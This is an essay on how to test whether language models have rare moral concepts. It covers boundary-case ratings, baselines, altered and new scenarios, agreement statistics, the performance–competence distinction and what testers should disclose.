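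Now suppose she is worn out from explaining the bullying to four other teachers, none of whom understood. She says nothing to the head because she can't face explaining it again, and she isn't thinking about whether the head would understand. The other teachers' ignorance caused her silence, but only indirectly, by tiring her out. The definition doesn't settle whether an indirect cause is enough for the concept to apply, so this is a useful boundary case.

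This head is vindictive, but he understands her perfectly. Last term he repeated her account back to her without a mistake, then moved her son to a lower class to punish her for complaining. Dina says her son had a cold.

Fear has silenced her, but her audience is competent in Dotson's sense, so a strict reader will answer no. Mohamed's description of smothering leads to the same answer, because it requires a speaker who sees her audience as "unwilling or unable" to understand her testimony as she means it, and this man would understand it. Joly Chock and Matheson, however, describe a risk that the audience will misunderstand *or misapply* the testimony. Using a mother's complaint to punish her child is arguably misapplying it.

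**A listener wrongly thought ignorant.** The new head grew up in a Roma family and would understand everything Dina told her, but Dina doesn't know that. The last three heads all dismissed Dina, so she expects the same from this one and says that her son had a cold.

A literal reader will answer no, as with the engineer in her new job, because this listener hasn't demonstrated incompetence. But Dotson's requirement is meant to exclude speakers whose doubts about a listener are unreasonable, and Dina's doubts look reasonable. *Testimonial smothering and domestic violence disclosure in clinical contexts* reports Beecroft's argument that speakers can reasonably expect incompetence against a background of injustice, and concludes that Dotson's condition is too restrictive. On this view, smothering can occur when a listener merely fails to show competence.

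The tester can also weaken the condition instead of removing it. Suppose the new head opens with "Children do take things to heart", and means it kindly. Dina now has what looks like a demonstration of incompetence. Dotson's third condition requires only that the incompetence *appear* to follow from pernicious ignorance, but her second condition makes no such allowance for appearances.

**Testimony softened but not withheld.** The head is again the one from the original case. Dina tells him that a few boys have been teasing her son, but leaves out that they follow him home and call him a thief.

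Mohamed calls this *smothering via altering* and argues that Dotson's conditions allow for it. The definition supports this reading because it limits smothered testimony to what the audience can handle, which may still leave some content. Someone could object that Dina has told the head something true and relevant, and that people soften bad news every day. The amount she leaves out probably matters, so it would be worth writing mild, moderate and severe versions of the case.

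Scholars haven't settled whether all of Dotson's conditions are necessary. Mohamed, for instance, thinks that at least the risk and the audience's signs of incompetence are. With graded ratings, the tester can leave the question open and see which reading competent users adopt.

### Comparing a model with a spread of ratings

The table shows hypothetical ratings of four of the variants by five people and two models. One model always answers 50. The other applies the conditions strictly and answers 0, 0, 0 and 100. The last three columns give average distances in points on the rating scale.

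| Variant | People's ratings | Between two people | "Always 50" model to people | Strict model to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tired after a night shift | 0, 0, 5, 10, 10 | 6 | 45 | 5 |
| Vindictive head | 5, 10, 20, 40, 75 | 34 | 30 | 30 |
| Head wrongly thought ignorant | 20, 40, 60, 70, 90 | 34 | 22 | 56 |
| Softened testimony | 60, 75, 80, 90, 95 | 17 | 30 | 20 |

On the two stories that people disagree about most, the model that always answers 50 differs less from people than they differ from each other. Its failure shows only on stories that people agree about, so a set of boundary cases needs to include some clear cases. The tester should also check whether the model ranks the stories in roughly the same order as people do.

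The strict model stays within or near the human range on three of the stories. It falls far outside that range on the story about the head who is wrongly thought ignorant, where these five people don't apply the definition literally. A model that had only the definition would probably make the same mistake.

Five raters are too few to give a reliable result for any single story. Even with ten yes-or-no verdicts that split evenly, the share of yes answers has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. Asking the model ten times doesn't solve this, because variation among one model's answers is different from disagreement between people.

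### Sixty counterexamples judged by people and a model

In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) measured how much people and a model agree about cases near the edge of a definition. They chose 20 ordinary concepts, such as *friend*, *game* and *to lie*, and Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple definition of each. A model then described a *counterexample*, a situation that the definition would misclassify. A second copy of the model, or a different model, revised the definition to deal with it, and the cycle repeated.

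In one part of the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 both wrote counterexamples and judged them. Five people, the two researchers and three philosophy graduate students, judged 60 of the same counterexamples. They accepted 32% on average, while Opus accepted 60%. Comparing each person with Opus on each item gives 300 comparisons. The person and Opus disagreed in 108 of them, and in 96 of those Opus accepted a counterexample that the person rejected. Opus may have been more lenient partly because it had written the counterexamples itself.

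One counterexample to the definition of a game as "an activity done for fun" was a stressed professional who doesn't enjoy playing poker, and everyone accepted it. Opus accepted another counterexample, children's make-believe with no fixed rules, and appealed to developmental psychologists and game theorists, but four of the five people said that make-believe without rules isn't a game. The people disagreed with each other about a third story, which tested the definition of accusing as saying that someone did something wrong. In it, a mother tells her child "You left the milk out again". Three thought this was a valid counterexample, one thought the definition handled it correctly, and one found the definition ambiguous.

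Drucker and Mahowald measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which adjusts raw agreement for chance using the same formula as Mancoridis and Hitzig's consistency scores. The agreement expected by chance depends on how often each judge says yes. Opus had a kappa of 0.42 with the people's majority vote, while pairs of people had kappas between 0.10 and 0.38.

A majority vote smooths out individual quirks, so it is easier to agree with than a single person is. Opus's agreement with the majority therefore doesn't show that it agreed with people better than they agreed with one another. Its agreement with single people ranged from 0.23 to 0.46 and averaged 0.33. Agreement between two people averaged 0.27, which is a small difference for 60 items.

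Two people gave the same verdict on 68% of the items on average, while Opus and a person did so on 64%. Kappa reverses this order because it discounts chance agreement, which is common between people who reject most items. A model can therefore have a respectable kappa while accepting almost twice as many cases as people do, so a tester should also report the acceptance rates.

The low agreement between people is the more important result for anyone writing an answer key. All five had academic training and were judging everyday English words, yet any one person's answers would have been a poor key for the others. People also rejected about two thirds of Opus's attempts at boundary cases in this sample, which is a reason to check the cases a model writes.

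Drucker and Mahowald tested what happens when a definition is revised each time a boundary case exposes a gap. Three models took turns at random for 50 rounds, and the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Its accuracy, as rated by Opus, rose a little in the first two rounds and then stayed level, while its conciseness rating fell from 4.9 to 1.7 out of 5. The share of counterexamples that Opus judged valid fell from 48% to 9%, so most later revisions addressed problems that didn't exist. Showing the models the earlier rounds made little difference.

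In a shorter run with Opus alone, some conditions repeatedly appeared and disappeared. The requirement that an expert must understand principles, for example, was added or removed about four times in each series of revisions.

Opus rated all of these definitions, and no people played the same game, so their definitions might also have grown longer without getting better. Still, a third or fourth repair probably won't help a tester much. Giving raters a heavily repaired definition would also defeat the purpose of asking them, because they would be applying the definition instead of using their own judgment.

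None of the 20 concepts is specific to a particular community, so a community term like *calling in* still needs its own test, with ratings from people who use the term.

### When the definition is only a slogan

*Ubuntu* is harder to test because the slogan "a person is a person through other persons" contains no conditions to remove. If a villager's brother steals from the burial fund, the slogan could support reporting the brother, because he has wronged the people who make him who he is. It could equally support settling the matter in the family, because that keeps him among those people. A model can therefore quote the slogan to defend either answer.

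The definition-only baseline should therefore be near chance, so a model with a better grasp of the concept can score well above it. But the tester can't use the definition to write the variants and has to get the relevant facts from people who use the concept.

One way is to tell the story to a small group of them and ask each person what would change their answer. They might ask whether the brother has confessed, whether he can repay the money, or whether a family has already had to go without a funeral. The tester then varies these facts separately and together, because one may matter only when another is present, as with the chocolate. Three yes-or-no facts give eight versions of the story. A second group, who haven't heard the first group's reasons, rates all eight.

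The wording of the question also matters. "What should the villager do?" is a request for moral advice, which a model could answer well without having the concept of ubuntu. A question that tests the concept is "Would settling this in the family show ubuntu?" Asking both is useful because people may answer them differently. Someone might think that settling it in the family would show ubuntu but that the villager should still report his brother. If people's two answers often differ and a model's never do, the model's answers about ubuntu are probably just its general moral opinions.

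### Whose ratings belong in the key

*Testimonial smothering* began as a scholar's term, so people who know the literature have a strong claim to say what it means. But they may be worse judges of the facts than Roma parents, who are more likely to know whether the head's remark is a sign of settled ignorance and what a mother risks by complaining. A tester can ask parents about those facts, then ask readers of Dotson whether the concept applies given the answers. It is also worth explaining the concept to the parents and asking whether they think it applies, because it is meant to describe experiences like theirs.

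Scholars don't always agree about a concept. *Testimonial smothering and domestic violence disclosure in clinical contexts* treats smothering as coerced. Joly Chock and Matheson class it as a form of epistemic paternalism, in which the speaker interferes with the audience's inquiry for the audience's own benefit. A rater who starts from the paternalism view may hesitate to call Dina's story smothering, since she is acting to protect her family, not to benefit the head.

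For *ubuntu* and *calling in*, scholars mainly describe how the community already uses the term. If scholars and the community disagree about a case, the community's use should normally take priority. But Väyrynen points out that competent insiders can be mistaken about which things a term applies to. An activist might describe an incident as calling in and then, after hearing the others' reasons, agree that it was a public shaming. The second round of ratings lets people correct such mistakes without an outsider overruling them.

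If scholars and community members still disagree, the tester should keep a separate answer key for each group. Suppose ten scholars all rate a story 10 and ten community members all rate it 90. A model that answers 50 matches the average but agrees with no one. It is more useful to measure the model's distance from each key. A model that is close to the scholars' key and far from the community's may have learned the concept mostly from articles.

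Members of the same community may also disagree about how to use a word. Shapiro and Roberts write that when speakers meet a case their word wasn't made for, they may settle whether the word applies, give it two senses, or coin new terms. When medicine made it possible for one woman to provide the egg and another to carry the child, people began to speak of biological and gestational mothers. "Smothering via altering" is a similar coinage.

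If ten competent users split six to four on a case, a tester who scores the majority answer as correct treats a disputed question as settled and marks four competent users wrong. It is better to publish all the ratings, along with who gave them and when. If the community later agrees on an answer, a newer model could learn it and then appear to do worse against the old answer key.

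## Combining the controls and reading the scores

A tester has to read the ratings for boundary cases alongside the other results. Each control rules out one explanation for a good score but leaves others open.

| Control | What it rules out | What it leaves open | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text audit | Copies and retellings in the texts the tester can search | Texts nobody outside the company can search, and familiar plots | Low for exact copies, high for retellings | The tester takes "no match found" to mean "never read" |
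| Definition-only baseline | Credit for cases that any reader of the definition could solve | Whether a model that only matches the baseline knows more than the definition | Low: a rewritten definition and a few runs | The model recognizes the concept under its invented name |
| Reworded cases | Dependence on the original wording | Memory of the facts and the verdict | Low: a rewrite and two readers per case | The rewrite drops a fact that matters |
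| Altered cases | Repeating the familiar verdict | Careless reading and suspected typos | Moderate: people must confirm every new verdict | The change doesn't reverse the verdict |
| New scenarios | Memory of a particular case | A recited definition, or a plot the model has met before | High: writing, screening and secrecy | The new cases are harder than the old ones |
| Boundary cases | Success through a literal reading of the definition | Whether people disagree about the concept or about the story | Highest: several competent users rate each case twice | The tester treats a split vote as a settled answer |

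A tester with little money should start with the baseline and the altered cases. The baseline takes only a few runs. The altered cases reuse published stories, but a model can't easily score high on them by remembering the originals.

Rewording is cheap too, but Kilov and colleagues warn that tests of this kind detect failures more reliably than they certify success.

### A test with invented numbers

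Suppose a tester has 40 published cases of a rare moral concept, a reworded and an altered version of each, and 40 new scenarios. Half the cases in every set are true examples, so a model that always answers yes scores 20 out of 40. One person who knows the concept but hasn't seen the items judges the published and new cases. The scores below are invented.

| | Published | Reworded | New | Original-altered pairs |
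|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 38 of 40 (95%) | 36 of 40 (90%) | 31 of 40 (77.5%) | 22 of 40 (55%) |
| Competent person | 38 of 40 (95%) | Not run | 36 of 40 (90%) | Not run |
| Definition-only baseline | Not run | Not run | 30 of 40 (75%) | Not run |

The model's average over the first three sets is 87.5%, which looks respectable and hides everything the tester wanted to know.

The two-case difference between published and reworded cases is too small to interpret. Even if two cases went from right to wrong and none went the other way, the paired test would give a p-value of 0.5. Rewording may still have lowered the score, since a test with 40 cases could easily miss a real loss of five or ten points.

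The drop from published to new cases is larger, at 17.5 points. To find out how precise that figure is, the tester can calculate its standard error. For two separate sets of *n* cases with scores *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, this is

√[*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)/*n* + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)/*n*] = √[(0.95 × 0.05 + 0.775 × 0.225)/40] ≈ 0.074.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. If testers repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true drop. Here the interval runs from about 3 to 32 points, so the model probably does worse on the new cases, but perhaps only slightly.

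### Subtracting the difficulty

The competent person also did worse on the new cases, by 5 points, so they may simply be harder. Subtracting her drop from the model's leaves

(95 − 77.5) − (95 − 90) = 12.5 points.

This estimate is less certain because it depends on four scores instead of two. If the four are independent, the standard error rises to about 9.5 points and the interval runs from about −6 to 31. The interval includes zero, so difficulty could account for the whole drop.

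With the same percentages, the interval would exclude zero at about 90 cases per set, where 1.96 × √(0.359/*n*) falls below 0.125. Here *n* is the number of cases per set, and 0.359 is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the four scores. But because the percentages would vary from one test to the next, a test of that size would detect a true difference of 12.5 points only about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would take about 180 cases per set. Nobody will find that many published cases of testimonial smothering, and for a concept that rare, comparing published cases with new ones can reveal only a very large effect of memory.

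Treating the scores as independent is a simplification, because the model and the person judged the same cases. If they missed the same two published cases, and the model also missed all four new cases that the person missed, the interval would run from about 2 to 23. If they had no errors in common, it would run from about −7 to 32. The tester therefore needs the answers to each case as well as the totals. Even the narrower interval would depend on just five new cases that the person got right and the model got wrong, too few for the formula to be reliable.

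One person's scores are also a poor measure of difficulty. If a second competent person scored 38 on the published cases but 33 on the new ones, using her scores would reduce the corrected drop from 12.5 points to 5. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* recommends giving people and machines the same items, recruiting enough people who haven't done the task before, and asking them how hard each item was. For a rare concept, the tester may need to recruit every competent user they can find.

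Subtraction works fairly well here because the model and the person both start at 95%. If the model had started at 70%, its drop in points would be harder to compare with hers, because a five-point loss means something different near the top of the scale than it does lower down.

### Reading the pair score

The model got both versions right in 22 of 40 pairs, or 55% (interval about 40% to 70%), which is better than the 25% expected from guessing. But it got 38 originals right, so in 16 pairs it judged the original correctly and then gave the same verdict after the deciding fact had changed.

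This is the best evidence in the test that the high published score depends on memory. A model that said yes to everything would make the same kind of error, but it would score only 20 on the published cases. The model may still have a milder tendency to say yes, and the tester should suspect that tendency as well as memory if 14 of the 16 alterations changed the correct answer from yes to no.

Two further checks would make the result easier to interpret. The first is to have competent people judge the altered cases. If they get 36 pairs right, the items are probably sound, but if they get 25, the alterations are confusing. The second is to ask the model the follow-up question about what happened in the story. If it misreports the changed fact in 10 of the 16 cases, only the other six are evidence that it misapplies the concept to facts it has understood.

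### Why 31 against a baseline of 30 is uninformative

The model did one case better than a reader who had only the definition. It would be natural to conclude that the model has the definition and nothing more, but these totals don't show that either. The baseline reader solved 30 of the new cases and missed 10, and the model could have reached 31 in very different ways:

| Right among the 30 the baseline solved | Right among the 10 it missed | Likely explanation |
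|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | The model applies the definition literally, even where competent users don't |
| 26 | 5 | It makes some mistakes on the easy cases and guesses the rest |
| 21 | 10 | It grasps something the definition leaves out but is unreliable on easy cases |

A guesser would get at most one of the ten cases right about 1% of the time, and all ten about 0.1% of the time. Either result would therefore be informative, even though the total would still be 31.

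More seriously, the competent person's score of 36 on the new cases isn't clearly above the baseline either. The difference is 15 points, with an interval from about −1 to 31. If the test can't reliably distinguish someone who has the concept from someone who has only read its definition, it can't show which of them the model resembles.

Adding more cases of the same kind would help slowly. Replacing some with cases that the definition doesn't decide would help more. If the baseline reader had scored 20 and the person still scored 36, the interval for the difference would run from about 22 to 58 points, and the gap would be wide enough for a model's score to be informative.

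### Good answers for the wrong reasons

The model's 38 correct verdicts on published cases illustrate what Haas and colleagues call the *facsimile problem* in their road-map for testing moral competence (*Nature*, February 2026). Freire, Nahon and colleagues explain in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) that the problem is to tell whether a model is reasoning about a moral question or reproducing patterns from its training data. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the fact that nothing in the models' design guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning shown in the answer.

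Haas and colleagues distinguish *moral performance*, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from *moral competence*, which is giving them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Moral competence is a stricter standard than concept possession, which requires only correct verdicts. Altered cases narrow the gap between these two standards. If a model changes its verdict when the deciding fact changes, and keeps it when an irrelevant detail such as the weather changes, its verdict at least depends on the right fact.

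According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of co-author Joshua May's university, the road-map recommends that testers write adversarial questions that models haven't seen before and that make it hard to guess the answer the tester wants. It also recommends repeating each scenario in different words and formats, and swapping in details that matter morally and details that don't. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference.

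In one of the road-map's examples, a man donates sperm so that his son can have a child. The child will be the son's genetic half-sibling, so a model that matches surface features might treat the case as incest. The trade-press article *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics* presents the case as unlikely to appear in training data, which was a good reason to choose it. But the example has now appeared in *Nature* and in the press, along with an explanation of the mistake a model might make, so a tester needs a new one.

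Adversarial questions can expose a facsimile, but passing a few of them is weak evidence of competence, because the model may be using a different shortcut that happens to work on them. A test also needs confirmatory evidence, meaning results that a competent model should produce and a model that is only reciting shouldn't. In the invented test, the obvious candidates are correct verdicts on both members of a pair and on the ten new cases that the baseline missed.

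*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* tries another kind of adversarial test, which challenges the argument a model gives for its verdict. Each type of argument comes with a set of critical questions about its individual steps, which are meant to make an imitation of reasoning break down. This could help with the 16 cases where the model kept its old verdict. But the literature on a concept contains objections and replies as well as cases, so a model might have memorized the objections and replies too. A model can also give up a correct verdict just because the questioner sounds doubtful.

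Accounts of the road-map differ on another challenge, *pluralism*. Freire and colleagues describe it as a problem with the models, which can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of a single stable one. *UAB Reporter* describes it as a problem with morality, which varies between cultures and areas of life, and reports a suggestion that developing culturally specific tests may take a joint global effort. A minority moral concept raises both problems. Its community may use the concept differently from outsiders, and a model may switch between the two uses depending on how the tester phrases the question.

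### Failing a test despite having the concept

A model can also have a concept and fail to show it. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies an older version of the distinction that Haas and colleagues use. The linguist Noam Chomsky separated what speakers know about their language (competence) from what they do with it (performance). For example, native English speakers sometimes say "I swimmed" even though they know the past tense of "swim".

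Firestone gives two examples of how researchers can tell a superficial failure from a real one. Babies drop their favorite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But when psychologists show them some objects resting on a surface and others floating in midair, the babies look longer at the floating ones. They apparently expect things to fall, and may drop their toys because they can't control their hands well.

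The other example had a different result. Chimpanzees who grow up around English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Signing doesn't require a human vocal tract, so his failure was stronger evidence that he lacked the ability.

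Firestone, writing mainly about image recognition, recommends giving machines the limits that people have, giving people the limits that machines have, and fitting the task to each. The second is the easiest to apply to a concept test. If the model must answer yes or no without asking questions, the competent person should have to do the same.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested the idea on language models by measuring the same ability in a more demanding and a less demanding way. One problem states that a chair and a coat cost $13 together and that the chair costs $10 more than the coat. In the demanding version, the model had to write the price of the coat, which is $1.50. In the less demanding version, Hu and Frank checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to $1.50 than to the tempting wrong answer. They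 also tested grammar in two ways, by asking the model which of two sentences was more grammatical and by measuring which one it assigned a higher probability.

Across four abilities, models did worse on the more demanding versions of the tests, and the difference was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training. Failing a concept test is therefore weaker evidence that a small model lacks the concept than that a large one does.

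Hu and Frank also distinguish task demands from difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic problem harder, while turning it into a story adds a demand unrelated to arithmetic. The corrected drop of 12.5 points may still partly reflect task demands, because the competent person's score can correct for difficulty that affects both her and the model, but not for a demand that affects only the model, such as an answer format it handles badly.

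Their models were small by current standards, so the effect might be minor for leading ones. But the research group RIET Lab tested how well twelve frontier models apply moral principles, and its follow-up experiments suggest that output format and task framing caused a large share of the low scores. *UAB Reporter* also quotes the road-map as describing models that gave opposite answers to identical questions, depending on whether they answered briefly in their own words or chose from a list.

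The less demanding format isn't always obvious. Hu and Frank treat choosing between answers as easier than producing one, but they cite a study in which models did better at producing answers. They suggest that the wrong options in that study may have been designed to be tempting.

To find out whether the 16 failures on altered cases are superficial, the tester could run all the pairs again in other formats. The model could explain its reasoning before giving a verdict, or answer in a sentence instead of one word. With a downloadable model, the tester could also compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no". If most of the failures disappear when the model explains itself first, the model can use the changed fact but doesn't always do so. If they persist in every format, as Nim's did, the better explanation is that the model lacks the ability.

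This check would be misleading if the tester gave the model help that supplies the concept. Asking it to go through Dotson's conditions one by one effectively gives it the definition, so a higher score would have to be compared with a baseline that had the same help. The check would also be misleading if the tester counted a case as right when the model got it right in any format. Guessing at random, separately in each of four formats, would produce at least one right answer on 94% of yes-or-no cases, so the tester should report the score for each format separately.

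### Could a model memorize every possible test?

New scenarios exclude memory of published cases, but the philosopher Ned Block described a machine in 1981 that could pass any test from memory. His target was the view that a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone types. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argues as follows:

1. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, though the number is enormous.
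2. A large and clever team could, in principle, list all the conversations in which one party always responds sensibly.
3. When a judge types sentence *A*, a simple machine finds the listed conversations that begin with *A*, picks one at random and types its second sentence, *B*.
4. When the judge replies with *C*, the machine finds the conversations that begin with *A*, *B*, *C*, and types the next sentence from one of those.

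The machine would answer sensibly for an hour, whatever the judge typed, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

Block compares the machine to Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones plays brilliantly, but his games are no evidence that he is clever, because the moves are other people's. A model that repeats the verdicts in a published article is likewise copying the article's author.

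The argument applies to a concept test with stories and verdicts in place of conversations. A system with a table of every possible story and its verdict would get every item right, including secret ones. No finite set of items can rule out such a table in principle, and no case would be unfamiliar to a system that had one.

Block would count a machine's intelligence as its own, rather than its designers', if they had built it with general methods for learning and solving problems. So his argument shows only that correct answers can't prove language models have concepts, not that the models lack them. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes even that, arguing that the linguistic behavior of Block's machine, rather than its internal process, shows it isn't intelligent.

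Block's table wouldn't fit in any real model. Suppose the stories in a test can vary in 100 details, each with two possible values. That gives 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>, different stories, and storing a yes-or-no verdict for each takes one bit. A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each has 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits, about 8 × 10<sup>16</sup> times too few. If a tester picks stories at random from this collection and the model judges nearly all of them correctly, it can't be looking up the verdicts one by one.

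This is a good reply to the idea of a complete table, but it doesn't rule out shortcuts. The rule "answer yes if a woman hides something from an official" takes up almost no space and yields an answer for every story. It would also get many cases of testimonial smothering right if the test writers kept reusing the same plot. A model with limited storage could also remember the published cases, since 40 stories of 200 words each take up only about 50 kilobytes.

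The variety of the items matters more than their number. Forty stories on which the obvious shortcuts fail are better evidence than 400 that all follow the same plan.

A tester who wants to know how a model reaches its answers could try to look inside it. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* reports that researchers can trace some causal links between internal states and outputs in smaller models, but not well enough to confirm that a verdict rests on morally relevant considerations. For now, testers have to infer the process from patterns of answers.

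### What to disclose

Readers can check that inference only if the tester publishes more than a total. A report on a concept test should include:

- The model's exact version, the dates of the runs, the prompts, and whether the model could search the web or reason at length. The dates matter because answers can drift, as GPT-4o's did on the trolley problem.
- The definition behind the baseline, where it came from, the invented word, and whether the model recognized the concept anyway.
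- The origin of each item, the date when any version of it first became public, and which texts the tester searched for copies. "Not found in Common Crawl" is a more honest entry than "uncontaminated".
- How the answer key came about, including who gave the verdicts, how they know the concept, whether they belong to the community that uses it, and how far they disagreed.
- The scores of competent people on every set, not just the published cases, with the number of people and how the tester recruited them.
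- Separate counts for the published, reworded, altered, new and boundary cases, with the pair score and an interval for every comparison the report relies on. The report should also give the method behind each interval, since assuming independence can change the conclusion.
- The verdict of the model, the baseline reader and each person on every item. In the invented test, this would show how many of the ten cases that the baseline missed the model got right.
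- Every format the tester tried and every item the tester dropped, with the reason. A tester who ran five prompts and reports only the best one has overstated the model's ability, and one who reports only the worst has understated it.
- Which comparisons the tester planned before seeing the results. With 20 unplanned comparisons and no real effects, one is likely to look significant by chance.

When new scenarios have to stay secret, the tester can still publish the verdicts by item number, along with each item's length, correct answer and tested condition.
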